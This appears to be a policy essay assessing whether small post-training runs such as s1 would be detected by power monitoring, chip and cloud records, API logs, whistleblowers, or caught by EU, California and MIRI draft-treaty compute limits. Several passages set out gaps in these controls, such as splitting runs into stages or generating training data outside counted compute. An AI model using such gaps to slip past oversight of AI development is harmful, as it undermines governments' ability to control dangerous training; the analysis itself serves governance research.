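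The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, combine documents from their stock-market listings with estimates of what their models cost to train. The figures are in dollars, and the final runs' share of FLOP may be higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the final runs' share of spending falls to about 12%.

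Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Copying clearly saves work at the scale of s1. *m1* (2025) describes models that another team fine-tuned to reason about medicine. The team says it used s1's training settings, although the learning rate it lists is ten times the one in the s1 paper. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took minutes on eight H100s, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on a thousand examples took a few hours on 16. The team needed new medical examples, but it didn't have to find out whether a thousand could be enough.

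### How much power does the final run need?

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, so sixteen draw 11.2 kilowatts and use about 4.9 kilowatt-hours in 26 minutes. To include the cooling and the rest of the servers, Morrison and colleagues multiply chip power by 2.09, which gives about 23 kilowatts and 10 kilowatt-hours. The true figure was probably a little lower, since Olmo 3's chips drew 560 to 660 watts during supervised fine-tuning.

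The same method gives a power draw of about 146 megawatts for a data center with 100,000 H100s. In a quarter of a second, that data center uses as much energy as the whole s1 run.

### Would a larger run stand out?

Small post-training projects vary widely in size. The final run for s1 took slightly less than 10 GPU-hours, and the whole project is estimated to have taken about 500. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student probably took a little over 1,000 GPU-hours, and Ai2 used about 100,000 for the reasoning-specific post-training of Olmo 3.

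On s1's 16 chips, 10 GPU-hours take 38 minutes and 1,000 take two and a half days. Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run on 224 chips, where 100,000 GPU-hours would take about 19 days. The table assumes these chip counts.

| Evidence | 10 GPU-hours | 1,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | No | No | Probably not |
| Chip purchases | No, unless the chips are new | Perhaps, if the chips are new | Probably, if the chips are new |
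| Cloud records | An ordinary small order | An ordinary order | A large order, but not a rare one |
| Teacher-API logs | Unlikely for 1,000 requests, possible for 59,000 | Likely for 800,000 requests to one company | Depends on the number of requests |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Unlikely | Perhaps | More likely |
| Released model | Yes, if it is public | Yes, if it is public | Yes, if it is public |

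These are rough judgements. The most detailed guide to the parts that depend on hardware is a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rate eleven ways of finding AI chips at six cluster sizes, from one H100 to 100,000. The ratings are their own assessments and do not come from trials.

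### Power and heat

Large sites have substations, transmission lines and visible waste heat. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 100. They list electricity monitoring only for clusters of 10,000 or more, and even there rate it only somewhat useful to a country searching its own territory.

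All three run sizes fall below those levels. Morrison and colleagues put the energy for Olmo 3's reasoning-specific post-training at 98 megawatt-hours. If Ai2 had done all of it on 224 chips, the chips would have drawn about 230 kilowatts, including cooling, for 18 days. That is ten times the power of the s1 run but less than 1/600 of the power drawn by a site with 100,000 chips.

Even someone who could measure the power directly would find it hard to tell what the chips were doing. Generating answers took about 87% of the energy in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and Morrison and colleagues describe that work as functionally identical to serving a model to users. The chips that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts on average, because they were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new answers.

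### Chip purchases and cloud records

Chip makers and server companies have records of who bought their products. Scher and colleagues rate these records as very useful to domestic authorities for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more, and somewhat useful for clusters of 16 or 100. For international inspectors checking that a government has declared everything, the records are rated very useful for clusters of 16 chips or more. Scher and colleagues don't expect any of the eleven methods they assess to find a lone chip.

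The records have gaps because of smuggling, which Scher and colleagues estimate has already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Finding small clusters is also slow, so their plan allows two years to locate those with between 16 and 100 chips, compared with one day for those with more than 10,000, starting when the treaty takes effect.

Sales records can show who owns chips, but not what the owner trained on them. Stanford's Marlowe cluster is a shared university facility, so nobody had to buy hardware for an s1-sized run. A university or company that already owns 224 suitable chips can also do a larger run of 100,000 GPU-hours without buying more hardware.

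If the chips are rented, the cloud company can observe more, because it knows which account rented how many chips, when, and for how much. At $2 an hour, the three run sizes would cost $20, $2,000 and $200,000. The smaller two would look like many other orders. The largest would be substantial, but MiniMax, which rents all of its research computing, spent about 700 times as much in a year.

A cloud bill alone does not show whether the customer was training a model or running one. The provider might learn more from the traffic between chips or from the customer's own description of the work, but it would need a reason to look. Cloud records are therefore probably most useful to an investigator who already suspects a particular customer.

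### What the owner of the teacher model can see

A company that sells access to a model can log every request, and the best-documented case of detection comes from such logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

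The total is consistent with the figures for the three companies. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary on the website aiproductivity.ai, lists more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 13 million for MiniMax. These add up to about 16.6 million, or an average of roughly 690 per account.

The figures add up correctly, but they are not independent evidence. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic for the MiniMax number. Fortune (2026) treats the account as an allegation. It also describes the alleged offence as a violation of corporate law, while the Anthropic statement it quotes refers to the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic competes with the three developers and is the only party that can see its logs. Those logs can show that an account requested many reasoning traces, but Anthropic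 has to infer what the customer did with them.

Anthropic probably detected the campaigns from more than their volume. According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Such a sudden change across many accounts suggests that one organisation controls them. Anthropic has responded with automatic classifiers, stricter account checks and data sharing with other AI companies.

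The s1 project sent Google 59,029 requests, which is 0.4% of the total for the campaigns Anthropic described and about two-fifths of the number attributed to DeepSeek. The follow-up, s1.1, needed only 1,000 new traces because the team had already chosen its questions. One and a half accounts in Anthropic's report sent about that many on average, and many ordinary customers presumably do too. The s1 team had no need to hide either set of traces and published both.

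The number of requests to a teacher model does not rise steadily with the size of the training run. By the earlier estimate, training DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 samples took between 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours. A developer who bought that many samples from a single company would send it five times as many requests as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning needs few or no requests to a teacher, so a run of 100,000 GPU-hours could leave fewer requests in a teacher company's logs than a run of 1,000.

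These logs exist only if the teacher runs on another company's computers. R1, which produced the s1.1 traces, doesn't have to be run that way.

### Staff and whistleblowers

The number of people who know about a project depends more on the organisation than on the GPU-hours used. The s1 paper has ten authors, and *Olmo 3* has more than 60. Repeating s1 with its published data would take far fewer than ten people, because most of the team's work went into choosing the examples and testing the method.

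Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 100 chips or more and somewhat useful for clusters of 16. They reason that many people help to build and operate a data center, including hardware vendors and cooling technicians. But most of these people would not know about a particular training run inside it, and they would have nothing unusual to report about a 26-minute run on a shared cluster.

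Whistleblowers can in principle expose a project of any size. Scher and colleagues rate them as somewhat useful to domestic authorities and very useful to international inspectors at every size from 16 chips up. They also assume that a country would sign such a treaty only if concern about AI was widespread, which would make people more willing to come forward. But a whistleblower has to know that a run happened and believe that it matters, and perhaps only one person knows about a run of 10 GPU-hours.

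### The released model

Outsiders can easily see even the smallest run if the developer publishes it. The s1 team released its weights, data and code, and outsiders know about the 7 GPU-hours because the team reported them. When a developer publishes only the weights, others can test the model and compare it with known base models, but they could not work out from the test scores how much computation the post-training took.

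A model's answers sometimes contain hints about its teacher. Denain and Wu mention an Andon Labs finding that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identified itself as Claude. They treat this as very weak evidence of distillation. The web now contains a lot of text written by Claude, so a model could pick up the name without anyone deliberately collecting Claude's answers.

If a developer keeps the model private, outsiders have no weights or answers to examine. If it offers the model as a service, users can test the model's abilities, and a popular service soon needs many more chips than training did. Both kinds of evidence appear only after the training run is over.

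## Would existing and proposed compute limits catch such a run?

No compute limit would have applied to the s1 run. The EU and California limits are more than a million times the compute it used. Even a draft treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence would allow the run without a permit.

### The EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses total training computation to decide which duties a provider has. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, report serious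 incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so post-training is added to pretraining. For s1-32B, the total is the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP Alibaba used to train the base model plus about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ for the fine-tuning. That is 35% of the threshold with or without the fine-tuning. A run of this size could push a model over the limit only if the base model's training compute was already within a millionth of it.

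A separate rule covers people who modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For s1's base model, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 260,000 times what the s1 team used. Even those who exceed this threshold have to document only the modification and the new training data.

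If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The lower limit is still about 7,000 times the compute used in the s1 run. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

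The one-third rule is most lenient for the strongest base models, which give a small run the most to work with. An outsider could train a model pretrained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, without becoming a provider. If post-training mostly brings out ability that the base model already has, a stronger base model is a reason to scrutinize modifications more closely, but the rule instead exempts larger modifications.

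Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* describes a draft with a much lower limit for modifiers, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which was a third of a fixed threshold. Orrick, however, describes the draft's test as the same as the final one. A fixed limit of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would have covered DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and possibly VibeThinker-1.5B, but s1 used hundreds of times less compute than that.

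The Commission also raised its general-purpose threshold to 10²³ after the consultation. Several models on its earlier list of examples fell below that level. Academic groups and non-profits, like the group behind s1, had trained those models for research, and the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

These duties also depend on someone placing the model on the EU market. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service the company sells. But a group that trains a model privately and keeps it for its own experiments has no duties under these rules, however much compute it uses.

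Under the Act, the Commission can still designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A specialist model such as VibeThinker-3B would be hard to designate on this basis, because it matches the leading models in competition mathematics but trails them by more than 20 points in science.

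Any change to the main threshold will probably raise it, leaving small projects even further below it, because so many models are expected to pass the current one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The EU did amend the Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) identifies the later dates for rules on high-risk AI systems as the most significant change. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

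### California's threshold

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency by frontier developers, sets a higher limit: it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. A reader notes this in a comment on a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

Counting fine-tuning compute toward a limit stops a developer from pretraining to just below it and doing the rest of the work afterwards. It makes no difference to a project like s1, because pretraining the model s1 started from, Qwen2.5-32B, took only about 1/29 of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit, and fine-tuning increased that compute by less than one part in 700,000.

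### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for much lower limits is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The United States and China would lead it, and its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets three limits on training:

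| Computation in a training run | New model | Model that already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban | Ban |

To get approval, a developer must submit all its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must be on site and agree in writing before the run starts. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

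The limit is stricter for existing models because some of them have open weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can't stop people from using the ones with public weights, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop large modifications to them.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines whose links carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

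The s1 team used 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unsupervised. Someone who owned two standard eight-chip servers could repeat the run without declaring anything. The team's own chips were part of Stanford's shared cluster, which presumably has more than 16 chips and so would be supervised. Inspectors there would have seen the chips at work, but the run would not have needed their approval.

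### Where the published runs fall

For the runs marked with an asterisk, only the GPU-hours are known, so the range is based on the assumption that the chips ran at between 10% and 40% of peak speed. The estimates cover only the post-training named in each row.

| Run | Estimated FLOP | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tina, to step 450 | up to 6 × 10¹⁷ | No approval needed |
| TinyLoRA, 13 parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
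| s1-32B | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
| Wind problem, to step 1,860 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed |
| R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student | about 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| R1's 32-billion-parameter student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| VibeThinker-1.5B* | 1.4–5.6 × 10²¹ | Probably no approval needed |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B | 8 × 10²¹ | Borderline |
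| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning stages* | 0.3–1.4 × 10²³ | Approval, possibly a ban |
| R1-Zero* | 0.4–1.4 × 10²³ | Approval, possibly a ban |
| MiniMax-M1* | 0.9–3.7 × 10²³ | Probably a ban |

The last three rows are for a base model that existed before the treaty, because the 10²³ FLOP limit applies in that case.

The s1 run is about 2,200 times smaller than the limit of 10²² FLOP. Even if its chips had run at full speed for all 7 GPU-hours, it would still have been 400 times smaller than the limit. VibeThinker-1.5B is much closer to the limit. At full speed, its 3,900 GPU-hours would come to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so an inspector who knew only the GPU-hours could not rule out a violation.

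The limits would miss the small-budget projects but catch the large runs that made them possible. R1-Zero would have needed approval at least. The agreement would have banned the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and of Qwen2.5-32B, which took slightly more. Without those runs, there would have been no R1 traces to copy, and the s1 team would have needed another base model.

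A developer might also stay under a limit by dividing the work into separate runs. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. That covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether consecutive stages count as one run. VibeThinker-3B went through at least half a dozen stages. If each counted separately, a project could use several times 10²² FLOP without ever needing approval. The EU avoids this problem for a model's total by counting compute cumulatively, but a small modification then adds little to a total that includes the base model's compute.

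### How far could 16 chips get?

At their full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform 16 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing each limit by this figure gives the shortest time in which the largest undeclared cluster could reach that limit.

| Limit | Full speed | 40% of full speed | 10% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days | 73 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 183 days | 2 years |
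| 10²⁴ FLOP | 730 days | 5 years | 20 years |

Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days, but they assume that the chips use an 8-bit number format, which doubles an H100's peak speed, and achieve half of that peak. They call these settings realistic but optimistic. Reinforcement learning would be closer to the last column, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

Sixteen undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring limit in a few weeks, but they would need years to reach the limit above which training new models is banned. The team chose the two limits to work together this way. MIRI says a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it.

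The time limit hardly matters for small-budget post-training. In 18 days, 16 chips could perform 10²² FLOP, enough for about 2,200 runs the size of s1. A group could try hundreds of training sets and keep the best model without any run coming near the threshold for approval.

### Why the limits are where they are

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. They limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and tests can reveal a dangerous ability only after the model exists.

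MIRI acknowledges in its post on the thresholds that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take either. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error in guessing text falls as pretraining grows, but they assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both are improving quickly. It is also hard to infer from a lower error whether a model can do something like AI research.

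The team calls its choice a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP will remain too little even if someone secretly develops better methods afterwards. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and therefore sets the limits below the computation used for today's leading models. It also expects any such treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP will train a more capable model than it would now.

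The lower limit had to leave room for ordinary users. At $2 an hour and 40% of peak, 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000 of H100 time, which is more than a hobbyist would spend by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless, but their evidence covers only models whose entire training used 10²² FLOP. It doesn't show that adding 10²² FLOP of training to a model that took a thousand times as much is harmless. The separate limit on post-training is ten times higher, at 10²³ FLOP.

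MIRI's team put safety ahead of practicality when it chose the numbers, and its post admits that the resulting 16-chip limit "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft suggests that the limit might one day have to fall to eight chips, even though small clusters are the hardest to find.

The admission matters more for the large limits than for the small ones. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s running at 40% of peak would reach 10²³ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁴ in less than ten months. A government that could find every 1,000-chip cluster but missed some 100-chip clusters could therefore miss a banned run. An s1-sized run is legal, so it doesn't need a hidden cluster.

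### Research restrictions and a list of approved methods

To address small runs, Scher and colleagues propose slowing down the research that makes them effective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cluster that inspectors have to worry about would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough for such runs, and the team does not want governments to monitor those computers.

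The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training across many small sites and methods designed to stay under the limits. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal. The technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban.

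For runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors also check the training code against the technical body's list of approved methods. A developer could use a method that was public before the treaty, but a new and unexplained method would suggest illegal research.

Neither measure would do much to prevent a repeat of s1. The run is too small to need approval, so inspectors would not compare its code with the list. The research ban might have stopped the original project, which was looking for a cheaper way to train a reasoning model. But the recipe is now public, and repeating it would not be new research. The ban could stop the next improvement of that kind, if someone enforced it.

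Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible for frontier research because few people can do that work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Many more people could improve a small fine-tuning recipe. In the draft, they put the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions, and concede that a project with a few researchers and common hardware would be harder to notice.

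A commenter on MIRI's post objects to relying on enforcing compute limits. The commenter thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence, and argues that a plan should not depend on policing runs that small because nobody realistically could.

The small-budget results don't support the commenter's estimate. Each run started from a model trained with vastly more compute, and none produced an important ability that the best models of the time lacked. But the conclusion about enforcement holds even if the estimate is far too low. If some low-compute addition to a public model would make it dangerous, no chip register would prevent that, and a ban on research could only delay the discovery. The draft protects against small runs only as long as models already public contain nothing dangerous for a small run to bring out. This is a reason to act before stronger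 models become public, and Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against waiting.

### Can longer answers replace training?

Compute limits are also weaker if a developer can stay below them and make up the difference with test-time compute. Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's paper on inference scaling, worried that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could be made to perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

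In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used public benchmark results to compare how many tokens models trained with different amounts of compute needed to reach the same score. To get 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ used 111,300. He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much test-time compute, although these token counts differ by a factor of 14. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

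The increase in computation may be smaller than either number. A model trained with ten times the computation usually has more parameters, so each of its tokens takes more computation to generate. If it had three times as many active parameters, generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take only about five times the computation. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that this makes tokens an imprecise measure.

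His stronger evidence against Ord's worry is that longer answers stopped raising scores beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined. Models with more training also scored higher at any given length. At the exchange rates above, a model would need about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens to gain the factor of 1,000 in Ord's example, and its scores would very probably level off first. On most of the tests, however, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

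The exchange also works less well on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training. It gained about five times as much from each increase in answer length on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. Each result rests on only two settings per model, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

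Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful. He did the work on a MIRI fellowship, mentored by one of the draft's authors. He acknowledges that his data are limited, since most of the tests cover science and mathematics and developers of closed models rarely disclose their training computation. He also did not examine repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker picks one, although this is the method most likely to help someone who has a program that can verify the answer.

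For small-budget projects, how a model compares with itself before and after reasoning training matters more. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation on GPQA, MATH and a set of mock AIME problems. A developer could therefore pretrain a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add a small reasoning stage and, on such tests, match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's model would be well below the EU's threshold, while the ordinary model would exceed it.

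Most of this gain comes from the first few tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, which Epoch AI's analysis implies give by far the best return per FLOP. These increases are also too small for any of these limits to catch. But a regulator can allow for a one-time gain by lowering the threshold once, and most new models already include reasoning training. Compute limits would be much less effective if small runs could keep producing tenfold gains.

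Ord's other worry is a loop that might do that. A model spends a long time on each problem, and a new model of the same size then trains on the best solutions until it can produce them quickly. The new model repeats the process, starting with more skill. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, improved in a similar way.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop exist, though no one can tell from public data whether any company is running one. By his median estimate, the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 73 each year. The estimate is very uncertain, and other ways of averaging his results give factors of 27 or 32,000. Even a 27-fold yearly fall would soon make large sets of reasoning traces affordable for small groups.

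The draft agreement could also fail to catch the loop. Writing solutions does not change a model's weights, so it does not obviously count as training. A developer could use 10²³ FLOP to generate solutions with an existing model, which the agreement allows even in monitored facilities, and then fine-tune on the best of them with 10²⁰ FLOP. The draft lets inspectors review data generation methods, but only for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Counting the computation used to generate a run's data would address this when a developer makes its own traces, but not when it uses traces that someone else has published.

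### Controlling weights, teachers or results

If compute limits can't catch small runs, governments could try to control what those runs depend on. The strongest candidate is the publication of powerful base models, because few companies can afford to train one, publication is easy to see, and the starting model affected the small-budget results more than anything the small teams did. A government could require tests before a company publishes the weights of a model above a certain capability level.

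Such a rule works only on future models, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It would also have to cover every country with a leading developer. Most of the small-budget work started from Chinese models, so an American or European rule would have changed little. The rule would also seriously hinder academic research, because universities need the same public weights to study reasoning models. The EU currently exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

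Restricting access to teacher models would achieve less. Companies could check customers' identities, limit requests or hide reasoning traces. These measures would hinder a project that needs 800,000 answers from the best closed model, but would hardly affect one that needs a thousand, uses an open teacher such as R1 or relies on reinforcement learning. They are therefore most useful for protecting closed models' lead over open ones, and become less useful as that lead shrinks.

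Capability tests address the real concern most directly, and EU law already leaves room for them. The Commission can designate a model even if it falls below the compute threshold, and under its guidelines it may in future use benchmarks to decide which models count as general-purpose. Because these tests come after training, they can inform a decision about release, but a group that trains a model in secret will not submit it for testing.

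But evaluators can use small budgets too, to find abilities that a single-attempt test of the base model would miss. Before a company publishes a model's weights, an evaluator could fine-tune the model on a few thousand traces, run some reinforcement learning and test the result. One s1-sized run costs about $14 in chip time, and a hundred might cost less than a single large agent evaluation. The results would not cover every method invented later, but they would show what methods already in public use can bring out, while the developer can still keep the weights private.
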